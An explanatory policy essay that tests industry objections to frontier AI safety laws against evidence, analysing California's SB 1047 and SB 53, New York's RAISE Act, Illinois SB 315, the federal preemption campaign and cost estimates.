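# Would Safety Rules for Frontier AI Stifle Innovation? The Industry's Objections Compared with the Record in Drugs, Devices, Cars, Aircraft and Nuclear Power

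## What the rules require and what the objection claims

Frontier AI regulation consists of laws and proposed laws that govern how companies develop and release the most capable general-purpose AI models. Statutes usually identify these frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them, often more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The rules apply to a few developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Lawmakers want to prevent rare and severe harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or escaping its developer's control.

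Positions on such rules have shifted since 2023, when OpenAI advocated licences for powerful models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine frameworks, reports that the US federal government has since come to oppose state laws on frontier AI over concern that overregulation would discourage development. Trade groups have made the same case in state capitals. Some developers disagree. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), chief executive of Anthropic, argued for federal legislation that would include mandatory testing and auditing.

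Drug makers, carmakers and other regulated industries also predicted that safety rules would stifle innovation, and in some of those industries researchers have measured what followed. Using that record requires care because "safety rules" can mean anything from publishing a document to waiting for a regulator's permission, and "stifle innovation" covers several different predictions.

### Five kinds of rule

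The list below runs from the lightest rule to the strictest, judged by how much each takes out of the developer's hands.

1. Publishing a safety framework, a document that sets out which dangers the developer tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a danger threshold. California's SB 53 requires one from frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but prescribes no particular standard for its contents, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) explained in its analysis *SB 53*.
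2. Reporting incidents. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, according to KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026).
3. Independent audit. From 2028 Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year, as the law firm Skadden set out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).
4. Mandatory testing. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and to document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave.
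5. Premarket approval. No US law imposes this on frontier AI. The familiar example is medicine, where a company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has judged the evidence and said yes.

The order is rough, and a single law often combines several of these duties. An audit can also be more intrusive than a test. The Illinois auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and has adequate internal controls, so the company must open its records to an outsider. The EU Act, by contrast, allows a developer to run its own evaluations. A clean audit also does not establish that a model is safe, because a developer could in principle pass by faithfully following a weak framework.

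The largest step is to premarket approval, because the other four rules let a developer release a model without anyone's consent. Some proposals fall in between, such as Anthropic's draft federal bill, which The Business Times reported in *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. It would let the government block a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. Under this kind of power, a developer can release a model unless the government acts to stop it, while under premarket approval the developer has to wait for permission. Several bills in Congress would require evaluation before release, but none had become law by late November 2026, according to a summary of an article by the lawyer Jonathan Tam.

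### The burden is the difference from current practice

Developers already do much of what the lighter rules require. Twenty companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate models before release. Many developers also publish a "system card" with each new model, describing its tests and their results. A system card satisfies California's reporting duty if it contains the required information.

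A rule's added burden is therefore what it requires beyond what the firm would have done anyway. For example, Amodei suggests that the law require developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successors. The Greek outlet InfoCom reported in *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) that Anthropic already plans to try a 14-day wait. The law would add 46 to 76 days for Anthropic and the full 60 to 90 days for a competitor with no such plan.

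The rules would burden some firms more than others because current practices differ. CSIS cites a 2025 index from the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, in which only three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. A testing mandate would cost the other four more than it would cost those three.

Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law, has answered the criticism that a rule asking for little that is new can do little good. He said the law's purpose is to remove the economic incentive to cut corners or abandon a safety plan later. On that view, the main burden on a careful firm is losing the freedom to change its mind. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British policy, likewise argues that rules built on existing practice can set a high standard without driving innovation offshore.

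### Seven claims inside one objection

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) points out that legal scholars have noted how often people assert, without evidence, that regulation will "kill innovation." Part of the problem is that the phrase covers at least seven claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

The simplest objection is that compliance will take enough money and staff time to cut into research. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, put the first-year burden of New York's bill at 1,070 to 2,810 hours per company, falling to between 280 and 1,600 hours a year afterwards. He got these figures by asking chatbots to read the bill, which legislators have since amended, and he asked for the total hours needed to comply rather than the hours beyond current practice. Even the top of the range gives the objection little support. At an assumed $200 an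 hour, it comes to $562,000, or about a tenth of one percent of the $500 million in revenue at which the main duties now begin. Company accounts would be better evidence, since such estimates are "notoriously unreliable", as AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* concedes. The objection fails if compliance spending turns out to be a trivial share of development budgets, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for a licensing regime, predicts it would be.

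Delay is a separate objection from cost, because a rule that costs little to follow can still delay a release. Objectors claim that while a finished model waits, users lose its benefits and the firm loses revenue. This objection is strong only against rules that developers must satisfy before release. Researchers can test it by comparing the time from the end of training to launch for models under the rule and models outside it. Time that the developer would have spent on its own tests anyway does not count as delay caused by the rule.

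Objectors also argue that legal uncertainty will make firms hold back lawful products because they cannot tell what the law requires. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, asks whether a ban on "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that improves the process of building AI, would cover a coding agent that tidies up a training pipeline. Rinehart asks why a developer that has passed an audit should still face a separate test of whether releasing its model was "unreasonable". Supporters of regulation predict the opposite. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025), a position paper on the EU Act, argues that clear law lowers costs by providing certainty. Both sides could be right about different statutes. If uncertainty is the problem, its effects should shrink once regulators publish guidance and courts rule on the hard cases.

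The fourth claim is that rules shut out small firms and open models. Many compliance costs are fixed, so they weigh more on a small company. *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, which favours regulation, concedes that 90% of small banks reported higher compliance costs under the Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking law of 2010, and that many stopped offering some mortgage products. Revenue thresholds are meant to prevent this in AI. If they work, the number of new entrants should not fall, and firms should not cluster just below $500 million to avoid the duties. Open models raise a different problem because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone can then download and alter a copy. No such developer, whatever its size, could meet a duty to shut down every copy on demand, which critics read into California's vetoed SB 1047.

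The industry also objects to a "patchwork" of differing state rules on the same product. According to UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, the Trump administration warned in an order that 50 regulatory regimes would make compliance harder, particularly for start-ups. The objection is about duplication and conflict, so the number of state laws is poor evidence for it. A company can comply with three laws for little more than the cost of one if all three accept the same document, but incompatible requirements in just two laws could cost it a great deal.

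The argument about foreign rivals is that rules at home will give the lead to China or some other competitor. In one version, developers move abroad to escape the rules. Moving would do little to avoid the state laws, which KPMG describes as covering any frontier model that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly within the state. In the other version, developers stay and fall behind rivals who face no such rules. The strength of this version depends on the size of the lead compared with the length of the delay. A six-week wait matters far more to a country two months ahead than to one two years ahead. Amodei accepts the concern and wants tighter controls on chip exports to China, to give American firms room to be careful.

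The last objection is that lawmakers are writing rules before anyone knows what to measure. Critics of SB 1047 warned that a fixed computation threshold would go out of date, catching routine models while missing small ones with dangerous abilities (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). In a second paper (2025), the Carnegie Endowment doubted that a regulator could easily keep such criteria current and suggested regulating the company instead of the model. The objection is weaker against disclosure requirements than against prescribed tests. The American Enterprise Institute is generally wary of regulation, but its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that outpaces prescriptive rules. One could assess the objection by counting the harmless models a threshold caught and the dangerous ones it missed.

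Evidence for one of these claims rarely applies to another. For example, evidence that drug approval takes years is useful for estimating delay under premarket approval, but almost useless for estimating the cost of publishing a safety framework.

### What counts as innovation

Researchers most often measure innovation by counting products launched, because the dates are public and the products are easy to list, but a trivial variant then counts the same as a breakthrough. Patents measure invention earlier in the process, but firms also file them to block competitors, and a firm that relies on secrecy may file few. The number of new firms entering a market shows whether it remains open, but not whether those firms make anything useful. Quality, such as the years of life a drug adds, is closest to what the public cares about and the hardest of the four to measure.

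Fewer new products need not mean less benefit. Suppose drug makers launch 20 new medicines a year, of which eight do nothing. A new law then requires proof that a medicine works. The eight disappear, and the expense of trials also keeps two of the 12 useful ones off the market. Launches have halved, from 20 to 10, but patients have lost only a sixth of the useful medicines and no longer pay for eight useless ones. If the two lost medicines were by far the best of the 12, however, the halving would understate the damage. Economists have argued for decades over which description better fits the fall in new drugs after the 1962 drug law.

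### Wrongful approval and wrongful delay

Any gatekeeper can err by letting through a harmful product (wrongful approval) or by holding back a good one (wrongful delay). Reducing one error tends to increase the other, unless the tests improve.

In an invented market, eight of ten new products are good, and each saves 100 lives a year. The other two are harmful, and each kills 500 people before its maker withdraws it at the end of the first year. Without a review, the products save 800 lives and kill 1,000 people in the first year, a net loss of 200 lives. A one-year review that catches both harmful products keeps all ten off the market for that year, so the net is zero. That is better than no review, but 800 people die whom the good products would have saved. If each harmful product killed 300 people instead of 500, having no review would save a net 200 lives.

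A three-month review that was just as accurate would leave the good products on sale for nine months and save 600 lives, which is a better result than either alternative at either level of harm.

The 1,000 deaths from wrongful approval could be traced to a product, and there would be families to testify and officials to question. The 800 deaths from wrongful delay would look like the result of illnesses the victims already had. Nobody could tell which of them a product would have saved, and most of their relatives would never learn that it existed. A regulator who expects blame only for the visible deaths therefore has reason to be too cautious. This is the most serious point in the industry's case.

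OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sided with the industry on which error is worse when he argued that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology", a remark that the Los Angeles Times' *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026) quoted with disapproval. But catastrophic risk complicates the usual account of which error stays hidden. Suppose instead that each of the ten products carries a one-in-10,000 chance of killing a million people. The expected toll is again 1,000, yet in about 999 years out of 1,000 nobody dies and the products look safe. Wrongful approval then stays hidden until a catastrophe happens. Compensation afterwards is no remedy at that scale, as *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, argues in calling for licensing.

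### Why a before-and-after comparison needs a control group

Suppose a country passes a safety law and product launches fall from 50 a year to 30. Launches might have fallen even without the law, because the easy discoveries had run out or investors had turned to something else, but opponents will blame the law for the whole drop. A control group, meaning a similar country or industry that the law did not affect, gives an estimate of what would have happened without it.

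If launches in a neighbouring country with no such law fell from 40 to 24 over the same years, then launches fell by 40% in both countries, and the comparison gives no reason to blame the law. If the neighbour's launches fell only from 40 to 36, a drop of 10%, then the first country could have expected about 45 launches, and the law would account for 15 of the missing 20. Both calculations assume that launches in the two countries would have changed by the same percentage without the law. Researchers can check that assumption against earlier years but can't prove it.

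If developers release more models in the years after California's law took effect, that will not show the law to be harmless, since releases might have risen faster without it. A control group is unusually hard to find for frontier AI because there are few developers, they sell almost everywhere, and a change that one state forces on a model will often reach customers in all the others. The closest substitute may be a model that goes on sale in one jurisdiction before another, since its training and quality are the same in both. But that comparison can measure only delay, and would miss any model that a developer decided not to build.

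## California's SB 1047 and the objections of 2024

Opponents of California's SB 1047 raised nearly all of these objections in 2024. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill that February, after publishing an outline for comment the previous September. The Senate first passed it 32 to 1. Opposition grew over the summer, and Wiener amended the text several times, most heavily on 15 August. The Assembly then approved it 49 to 15, the Senate gave final approval 29 to 9, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Some of the best-known letters against the bill therefore describe provisions that had been removed by the time it reached him.

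### What the final bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. A company that fine-tuned such a model (trained it further on additional data) took on the same duties if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

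Under the bill, before training a model, the developer had to secure it against theft, build a way to shut it down, and write and publish a "safety and security protocol", the bill's name for a safety framework. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It had to keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat its tests, and it could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It had to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year.

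The bill did not require a developer to get anyone's approval before releasing a model. The developer would judge the risk itself, release the model, and send the state's Attorney General a statement of compliance within 30 days. The bill therefore required testing and an audit, which is much lighter regulation than premarket approval.

If a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model at the cost threshold, the maximum was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Courts could also award damages and issue injunctions.

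### What the August amendments removed

*SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* lists the changes. Calvin wrote it for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that sponsored the bill.

| Subject | Before 15 August | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of conduct | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law |
| Annual certification | Signed under penalty of perjury | Signed statement, with no new criminal liability |
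| Civil penalties on developers | Available without any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| Fine-tuning | Covered above 3 × 10^25 operations, whatever the cost | Must also cost more than $10 million |
| Regulator | A new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency, overseen by a nine-member board |
| Tests | Developer specifies them before training | Developer records them before release |

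An earlier change also affects how to read the letters. In June the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) removed the "limited duty exemption", which had excused developers from some duties if they could determine before training that a model would lack hazardous capabilities.

### Guarantees and jail

A coalition of free-market policy groups claimed that developers would have to guarantee, before training a model, that nobody could misuse it. The coalition based this claim on the bill's limited duty exemption. The claim overstated the early text, since a developer that could not claim the exemption could still train its model under the bill's ordinary duties. The claim was also wrong about the final bill, under which a developer that took reasonable care would have complied even if a criminal later misused its model.

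More than 140 companies signed a letter organised by Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. They warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software." Wiener (2024) replied in July that perjury means knowingly making a false statement under oath, so an honest but mistaken forecast would not qualify. He was right about this, and the jail claim was wrong about every version of the bill that contained the perjury clause.

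The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued more carefully that company officers would have to swear, under penalty of perjury, to the size of risks that nobody could measure. It expected their lawyers to tell them to list every conceivable danger, which would make the documents less informative. The firm described the perjury clause accurately on 2 August, but the amendments removed it two weeks later.

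Wiener also made a mistake in the same exchange when he told the two investment firms that the Attorney General could sue only if a catastrophe followed a developer's failure. The bill at that point allowed civil penalties even if no harm had occurred, and the final version still allowed them when there was an imminent threat.

### Start-ups

Wiener's main answer to the start-ups was that the bill did not apply to them, because few could spend $100 million training a single model. Andreessen Horowitz replied that several young companies in its portfolio had raised more than that to train models, and that the bill covered fine-tuning whatever it cost. The point about fine-tuning was correct at the time, but its practical importance in 2024 is doubtful. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, the 3 × 10^25 that triggered the fine-tuning rule would cost $30 million. The worry was that the rule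 would cover smaller firms as computing became cheaper, and the $10 million minimum added later dealt with much of it.

In other parts of its argument, the firm misread the bill. It claimed that the law would apply to anyone who modified a covered model "in any way", but the bill imposed its safety duties only on developers, meaning those who trained a covered model or fine-tuned one using more computation than the threshold. The firm also said that three existing models exceeded the fine-tuning threshold, but it counted the computation used to train them from scratch. The threshold applied to the extra computation used to alter a model that the bill already covered.

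The free-market coalition had a stronger objection about falling training costs. One company might spend $110 million on a model and take on all the bill's duties, while a rival later trained an equally capable one for $90 million and took on none. The final bill still worked this way. Supporters could answer that the cost threshold kept small firms out of the bill's scope, but it also meant that a dangerous model could be exempt just because it was cheap to train.

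### Open models

The AI Alliance, an association of companies and universities that favours open development, was among the critics who feared that developers would have to shut down downloaded copies of their models. The Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* also criticised the limited duty exemption, so it was addressing an earlier version of the bill. The concern about shutdown was reasonable because the June text required the ability to shut down "a covered model" without stating who had to control it. The final text limited the duty to models and copies "controlled by a developer", so a company that had published its weights would not have had to shut down anyone else's copy.

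But the Alliance had also asked that developers answer only for what they control, and the amendments did not go that far. The final bill required a developer's tests to consider what might happen after other people modified the model, for instance by stripping out its safeguards. It barred release if the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A company that publishes a model's weights cannot monitor users or cut them off, as it could if it sold access to the model on its own servers, so it would have had to show that the model was acceptably safe in other people's hands. This would have added little beyond the testing if the model had no dangerous abilities. As the bill intended, it might have meant keeping the weights private if the model could help someone build a biological weapon.

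The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) raised a related fear, that the bill would deter small businesses from building on open models. Nothing in the final text placed a safety duty on a business that merely used such a model or fine-tuned it cheaply. The bill could have hurt small firms only indirectly, if it had led large developers to stop publishing their most capable models. No model trained with more than 10^26 operations was openly available when the AI Alliance wrote, so small firms would have lost access only to future models.

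### Would companies leave California?

Y Combinator claimed in its letter that the bill would not burden companies outside California and that innovation would leave the state as a result. Wiener answered that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it had its headquarters. A company could therefore have avoided the bill only by giving up its business in the world's fifth-largest economy.

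Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that no clause in the bill limited it to companies doing business in California. The final text has no such clause either, and it defines a developer as whoever trains a covered model, without mentioning location. Because courts presume that a state's law applies only within its borders, the firm inferred that developers could avoid the bill by leaving California. That inference is less secure, because the bill regulated making models available as well as training them, and a Texas company that offered its model to Californians would still have been making it available in California. Wiener's practical argument was probably stronger, but he treated the question as settled when a court would have had to decide it.

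His answer was also weaker against the possibility, raised by Representative Zoe Lofgren, that companies would "simply not release models in California." Whether a developer would give up that many customers depends on how costly it finds the rules, and neither side offered an estimate.

Both sides argued from history instead. Wiener recalled that people had predicted an exodus over California's privacy law and had declared Miami and Austin the new centres of technology, and that San Francisco had then recovered. Andreessen Horowitz countered that California ranked ninth among the states for new technology businesses in 2023, that San Francisco and San Jose had both lost technology jobs, and that Tesla had moved its headquarters to Texas. Neither account separates the effects of regulation from those of housing costs, taxes or the industry's usual ups and downs, so they give little guidance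 on what the bill would have done.

### OpenAI and the case for federal rules

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on 21 August, six days after the amendments. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the bill would "slow the pace of innovation" and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. He did not identify any duty that would delay a model or estimate how long any delay would last. For support he cited letters from members of Congress dated 7 and 15 August, which addressed the bill before its final changes. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged on 19 August that the amendments had added "flexibility and clarity", though they still saw substantial problems.

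Most of Kwon's letter was about who should regulate. He wanted federal agencies to handle biological, chemical and nuclear risks because they have the expertise, and he warned of a patchwork of state laws. He described the bill's subject correctly, and his argument would apply even to a well-drafted bill. The Chamber went further and claimed the bill would duplicate federal work. Yet the federal measures Kwon listed were largely voluntary commitments, an executive order and bills Congress had not passed. SB 1047 would have made similar promises enforceable, and it included a clause under which it would yield to any federal law that preempted it.

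Wiener relied heavily on those promises. He argued that the large developers had already committed to safety testing at the White House in 2023, so a law requiring it could hardly cripple them. For a company that kept its word, the added burden would have been the outside audit, the Attorney General's access to unredacted documents and the threat of penalties. In making this argument, Wiener did not address how heavy that burden would be.

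Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator both called the bill vague, and that complaint still applied after all the amendments because the final version relied on what was "reasonable". It directed courts to consider, among other things, whether a developer's protocol was better or worse than those of its competitors. A developer could not have known in advance exactly what would count as reasonable, and the standard would have changed as competitors improved. The sponsors replied, correctly, that negligence law already holds everyone to reasonable care, but courts had no experience of applying that standard to catastrophic risks from AI.

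### Anthropic and the academics

Anthropic did not back the bill in early summer but proposed changes. *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) reported that Wiener accepted several of them and believed he had met the company's "core concerns". Anthropic then gave the amended bill cautious support, while Google, Meta and OpenAI remained opposed. Anthropic would also have had to comply, so its change of position is some evidence that the remaining duties were bearable for a large developer. It does not show that they were bearable for companies with different plans, such as Meta, which publishes its models' weights.

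Academics also disagreed about the bill. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, endorsed it. *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quotes Hinton calling it a "very sensible approach" to balancing benefits and risks. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had recently founded an AI company, opposed the bill, and Representative Nancy Pelosi cited Li in opposing it too. In *Lies and deception*, Lovely accused Li and several members of Congress of misdescribing the bill. University researchers had little to fear from the bill's duties, since hardly any could spend $100 million on a model. The main risk to them, as to small businesses, was losing access to open models, which they needed for research.

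### The veto

Newsom (2024) did not adopt the industry's main predictions in his veto message. He did not mention companies leaving, and he rejected the view that California had no role in addressing national security risks, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted". He also agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

He objected to how the bill chose its targets. He argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. He added that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large one. The bill did ignore the setting, but the claim about basic functions is harder to reconcile with the text, which required a developer to assess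 a model before releasing it and did not require a new assessment for each ordinary use.

Wiener complained that Newsom was faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who had supported the bill, argued in his newsletter thezvi that Newsom's stated reasons could not be the real ones, since Newsom had earlier worried about a "chilling effect" and would have been even less likely to sign a broader bill. That is a guess about motive, but the tension he pointed to is real, because extending the rules to small models would have imposed costs on the firms that the cost threshold protected.

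### Predictions that nobody could test

The veto left every forecast about the bill untested. It came a month after the final vote, and the annual audits would not have begun until 2026. No developer hired an auditor or held back a model because of the bill, or faced a claim under it for failing to take reasonable care. California's continued lead in AI doesn't prove Wiener right, because companies never had to decide whether to stay under his rules. The industry also can't credit the veto for any later success, because there is no control group.

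SB 53, the successor that California enacted in 2025, is less strict than SB 1047. For example, it does not require developers to maintain the ability to shut down a model, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in comparing the two bills. Even a complete record of SB 53's effects would therefore not show how much SB 1047 would have burdened developers.

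## State laws since 2025 and the objection to fifty different rules

Within two years of the SB 1047 veto, three states had enacted laws on frontier AI. Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December and an amended version in March 2026, according to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which had passed the state Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The Daily Herald reported that the bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, compared it with the safeguards that governments built for cars, electricity and air travel.

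Industry groups object less to any one of these laws than to the number of states that might write their own. Lawyers disagree about whether the three laws already form a patchwork. Skadden wrote that Illinois had added to an "emerging patchwork", while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) described them as sharing "the same core regulatory template".

### What the three laws require

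The table relies mainly on the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Developers with the main duties | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
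| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Registration | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones | Same as New York |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for registration, 1 January 2028 for the framework and audit |

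New York's law originally differed more from California's. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred the release of models that posed certain risks, as the Carnegie Endowment noted at the time, but the amended law has no such ban. The amendment also adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Earlier drafts required outside audits, but the final version does not, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

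A smaller company that trains a frontier model has lighter duties. It must publish a short report with each model, including its release date and intended uses, and it must report critical safety incidents. The civil penalties in California and New York for breaking these rules apply only to developers above the revenue threshold.

### Where the duties conflict

The California and New York laws do not conflict in the strict sense, because a company can obey both. The final text of California's SB 53 lists ten subjects that a safety framework must cover. New York's amended RAISE Act, set out in the State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), lists the same ten in almost the same words. New York requires them to be described "in detail", so a framework written for New York should also satisfy California. Both states accept a system card in place of a separate report on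 each new model.

The incident deadlines differ more, and The Paypers, a trade news site, cited the gap between 72 hours and 15 days as a sign that the rules are not uniform. A developer can still meet all three deadlines by sending its report everywhere within 72 hours, and California and New York ask for the same four pieces of information. The burden comes from New York's short deadline, which a developer would face even if no other state had a law.

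Some costs do rise with the number of states. A large developer must send incident reports and quarterly risk summaries to a different office in each state. It must also register in New York and Illinois and pay a share of what each spends on administering its law. Once all the duties are in force, a developer that broke its own safety framework could also owe a $1 million penalty in each of the three states for a first violation. If all 50 states copied California's law word for word, the maximum penalty for the same failure would be $50 million, although only a company that broke the rules would pay it.

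The state laws could also become less alike. New York's new AI office may add reporting and publication requirements by regulation. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer. If the legislature changed them, a company might be covered in one state and exempt in another. Federal rules could reduce the duplication. California and New York can let a developer satisfy their incident-reporting duties by meeting an equivalent federal standard, and Latham & Watkins describes a broader clause in Illinois's law that could extend this to its other requirements.

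The annual audit in Illinois is the largest real difference among the three laws, as DLA Piper (2026) also concluded. It adds a duty without contradicting the other two laws. The auditor must have experience with experts in frontier model safety and no financial ties to the developer, and the developer must not make payment depend on the result. The developer can protect its secrets by requiring the auditor to work on its premises or by restricting note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

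### The cost to one developer

Latham & Watkins expects that a company already prepared for California and New York will need "only modest adjustments" for Illinois until the audits begin in 2028. This is useful evidence because a law firm that sells compliance advice has little commercial reason to understate the work, but the firm does not estimate the cost in dollars.

Rinehart's chatbot-based estimate for New York, at most about 0.1% of $500 million in revenue, was for the bill before it was amended. That version included audits and the ban on unreasonably risky releases, so the estimate probably overstates the cost of the final law.

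The cost of the Illinois audit is harder to estimate. Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify at first, because financial auditors may lack the technical knowledge and AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or independence. Early audits could therefore be expensive. Even so, an audit would have to cost $5 million a year to reach 1% of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and the same fee would be a smaller share of a larger company's revenue. Revenue is an imperfect measure of what a developer can afford, since a company with $500 million in revenue can still lose money, but the threshold does exempt start-ups with few sales.

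### The campaign for a single national rule

In March 2025, OpenAI asked the federal government to override state AI laws that risked "bogging down innovation", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025). States had more than 781 AI bills pending at the time. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, put the number above 1,000 in his testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads* and argued that California and New York should not set policy for the whole country.

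Congress first considered a ten-year moratorium on state and local AI regulation. According to the Center for American Progress (2025), a think tank critical of the plan, Senator Ted Cruz's first version dropped an exemption for criminal laws and would have bound every state. After the Senate parliamentarian raised concerns, he tied the moratorium more closely to federal broadband grants. The think tank argued that the new wording probably still put the whole $42.5 billion grant programme at risk, not just the $500 million the bill would have added. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

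The vote does not show that senators thought the patchwork harmless, since a senator could want one national standard and still reject a moratorium that didn't supply one. Opponents also objected that the moratorium offered no federal rules in exchange. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity*, a paper opposing a ten-year ban, said the ban would replace state laws "with nothing" and could block lawsuits by people whom AI systems had injured or defrauded.

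That autumn, President Trump, Cruz and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce again backed a moratorium, which Congress might attach to the annual defence bill, S&P Global (2025) reported. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365. Under the order, a Justice Department task force would challenge the states' AI laws, and any state whose laws counted as "onerous" would lose access to some of the broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). However, an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

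Free-market groups then made a narrower request. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) supported temporarily suspending certain state laws while Congress developed a national framework. By November 2026, the sponsors of the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, were rewriting it so that stricter state laws would stay in force.

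The history of preemption gives the industry some support. The Carnegie Endowment found that Congress tends to act once conflicting state laws have started to multiply but before they are entrenched, so waiting for serious conflicts could make a national rule harder to pass. It also found that differing state laws usually don't justify preemption unless the industry sells in a national market and the savings from uniform rules outweigh the benefits of local choice. Frontier AI developers do sell the same models everywhere, but it is less certain that uniform rules would save much while the three state laws are so similar. Congress also usually supplies a federal rule when it displaces state ones, which the 2025 moratorium did not do.

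Critics of preemption say its advocates have not shown that differing state laws impose large costs. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn't Cut States off*, an essay answering Thierer and a co-author, called the costs "relatively modest" and criticized the two for not estimating them, though it did not measure them either. It also argued that the real choice was between state laws and almost no lasting federal law.

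### The $600 billion estimate

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) lobbies for companies including Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, as CFO Dive noted. Its paper *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), by chief economist Trevor Wagener, estimates that preemption would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off from 2026 through 2035. That total includes $39 billion from lower contractor prices and $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster economic growth.

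The contractor figure starts from the roughly $1.3 trillion that the government would spend on professional services over ten years. Wagener took a 15% productivity gain for workers who use AI from CCIA's own research. He assumed, without offering evidence, that uniform rules would raise AI adoption by 20%, and multiplied the two to get a 3% saving. That calculation works only if an additional 20% of all the contractors' workers start using AI. If adoption instead rose by a fifth, from 40% of workers to 48%, the saving would be 1.2%, or about $16 billion.

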